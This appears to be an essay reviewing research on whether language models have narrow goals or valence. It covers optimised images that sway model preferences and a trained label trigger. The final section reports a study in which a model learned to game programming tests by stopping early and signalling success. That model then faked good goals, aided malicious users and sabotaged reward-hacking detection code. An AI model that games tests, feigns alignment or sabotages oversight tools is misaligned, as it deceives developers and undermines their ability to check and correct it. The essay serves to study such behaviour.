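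People see only coloured static in these images, but models described them as kittens, baby pandas, smiley faces, or a smiling woman holding a laughing baby. In this respect the images are more like adversarial examples than painted gull heads. They also had little or no effect on models other than the one they were optimised for, whereas the same dummy egg can attract many gulls.

Besides changing models' choices, as intended, the images raised the models' self-reported happiness from 5.3 to 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The models' writing also became more positive in tone, and their scores on general tests of ability did not fall meaningfully.

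In another experiment, a model repeatedly chose among four options without knowing what each would show it. One led to optimised images, one to appealing natural images, one to unappealing natural images, and one to images optimised to be disliked. The model had to try each option once and could then choose freely. Over 100 rounds, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B chose the optimised images 61% of the time, Qwen 3 VL 32B 78% and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B 82%, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

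This goes further than most of Tinbergen's tests in one way, because the models learned which option led to the image and kept choosing it. But naming one of four options is a simple action. A model that solved a difficult problem to reach the image would be better evidence that a system can use sophisticated means to pursue such a target.

### Do the images only fool the preference measure?

An optimised image might make a network more likely to answer "A" without revealing anything about what the model pursues, just as a faint pattern can make a network label a panda a gibbon. Ren and colleagues reply that they optimised the images only for the forced choices, but the model's self-reports and tone changed too. They take this as evidence that the measures reflect something in common.

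Their reply is good evidence against the idea that the image only disturbs one answer, but it does not rule out a crude detector. If static looks to a model like a laughing baby, we would expect it to rate the image highly, describe it cheerfully and choose it again, as a person would with a real photograph of a laughing baby. The model's preference could be ordinary and the mistake entirely in what it sees. Researchers could test this by telling the model that the picture is noise designed to attract it, then checking whether the model still chooses the picture.

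Misperception is a poor explanation for the result with the optimised text, because the passage does describe a cosy afternoon. But the model loses nothing by making a hypothetical choice, whereas a gull that neglects its own eggs for a dummy can lose its brood. The model will get neither the afternoon nor the cure for cancer, and it may be judging which description sounds more pleasant.

*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* came closer to testing whether models would give something up for optimised images. The researchers offered the images as a reward for complying with requests that models normally refuse. Compliance rose, but in most cases by less than 5 percentage points, so the attraction was usually too weak to overcome the models' safety training. This is evidence against the image having become a dominating goal, but it is little evidence about weaker preferences.

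Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, suggested another possibility to Gioino, that the model may be playing a character and reporting what a helpful assistant would feel. The prompts could encourage this. Williams (2026) points out in *Do bots feel bad?* that asking a model which experience made it "more happy" presupposes that it can be happy.

Williams assesses the evidence that language models have "functional valence", meaning states that play the same role as pleasant and unpleasant feelings, whether or not the models are conscious. He accepts that researchers have found internal states that vary from positive to negative, differ in strength, and respond systematically to what the model reads. But preferences, beliefs about what is valuable, and role-play could all have these properties.

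He looks for four further signs of valence and finds the evidence for each incomplete:

- Pleasant states should make an agent seek more of what it is getting, and unpleasant ones should make it seek less. Ren and colleagues gave models a way to end conversations, and models tended to use it more in conversations that they rated badly. However, the relationship was much weaker in some models than in others, and a model might end a conversation because it judges the subject inappropriate.
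- Valence may act as a common currency for comparing different kinds of options. Fitting scores to a model's choices shows that they are fairly consistent, not that the model uses such scores to choose.
- A model should distinguish its own states from those of others. Anthropic researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same internal representations for its own apparent emotions, a user's and a fictional character's.
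- Moods affect attention, memory and judgement in people and other animals. None of the three main studies that Williams reviews tested for this.

In a footnote, Williams says that the optimised inputs are "more like superstimuli" than drugs. A drug changes the user's internal state directly, whereas these models chose an image to look at. He proposes a "painkiller test", in which a model could press buttons that directly raised or lowered the internal activity thought to encode valence. A model that learned to press the button that raised this activity would be acting to change its own state.

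His critique weakens claims about AI wellbeing more than it weakens the comparison with gulls. A system can have a narrow goal without feeling pleasure, so the experiments could still be evidence about goals even if the preferences they measured involved no pleasure. Role-play is a bigger problem for the comparison, because if changing the character changes the preference, the goal belongs to a role that the model can stop playing.

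Williams describes a 2026 study in which Gilg and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that tracked how much a model preferred each task. Strengthening this pattern could make Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. This is better evidence of a real cause of choice than any score fitted to behaviour. But removing the pattern left the model's normal choices almost unchanged, the same intervention failed in a larger Qwen model, and the preferences varied with the character the model was playing.

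*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) also found mixed results. Some models' stated preferences generally matched their behaviour, but models' answers to questions about their welfare were generally inconsistent when the questions were reworded. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) is more optimistic about measuring welfare states. It proposes checking whether several measures of a state agree, whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it, and whether a model trained to have a different state still differs from the original after both have the same conversation.

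The optimised images do fairly well on the first of these checks, and repeated choice is a modest step towards passing the second. Neither check can distinguish a narrow goal from a crude detector, because a model that mistook static for a laughing baby could pass both. For now, the best explanation for the images is that they exploit detectors, and the text is weak evidence of odd preferences.

### When learning to cheat spreads

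Researchers can train a language model so that a label alone triggers a change in its behavior. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small Google model to answer sometimes as "Alice" and sometimes as "Bob". Alice answered questions correctly when they were labeled "Distribution: A" and refused the same questions when they were labeled "Distribution: B". Bob did the reverse.

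When Barzdukas and colleagues then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, the model learned to answer as Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions and fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B. The model still had the ability to answer the B questions, but an arbitrary label now determined whether it used that ability. The label was a crude trigger for a skill, and the researchers stress that they built this trigger artificially. The result does not show that the model had a narrow goal or that it failed to recognise the questions.

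Training on realistic tasks has produced a very different result. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task. They gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic where the cheats worked. One cheat made a program stop early and signal success, so that it seemed to have passed its tests.

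The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It pretended to have good goals, cooperated with malicious users, and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

The model's cheating came with changes in situations that had no programming test to pass. An isolated trigger would not explain these changes. A model that had merely learned to respond to a test by making it report success should cheat where there are tests and behave normally elsewhere. Similarly, a herring gull that rolls a giant egg into its nest does not also become worse at feeding its chicks.

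When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The tests and the rewarded cheats were the same in both cases, so the cue and the response cannot explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to behave badly in other ways, and that rewarding forbidden cheating strengthened this whole pattern. Rewarding permitted cheating would strengthen it less, because cheating with permission is less like the behaviour of a bad character.

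The result is therefore not an example of a narrow goal. The crude detector was the developers' own test, not part of the model, and it could not distinguish a working program from one that had stopped early.

Safety training with ordinary chats made the model behave well in similar chats, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks. Its behaviour therefore still depended on context, even though the original effect had spread well beyond programming tests. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues chose tasks they knew the model could cheat on and told it how, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training would have the same effect.
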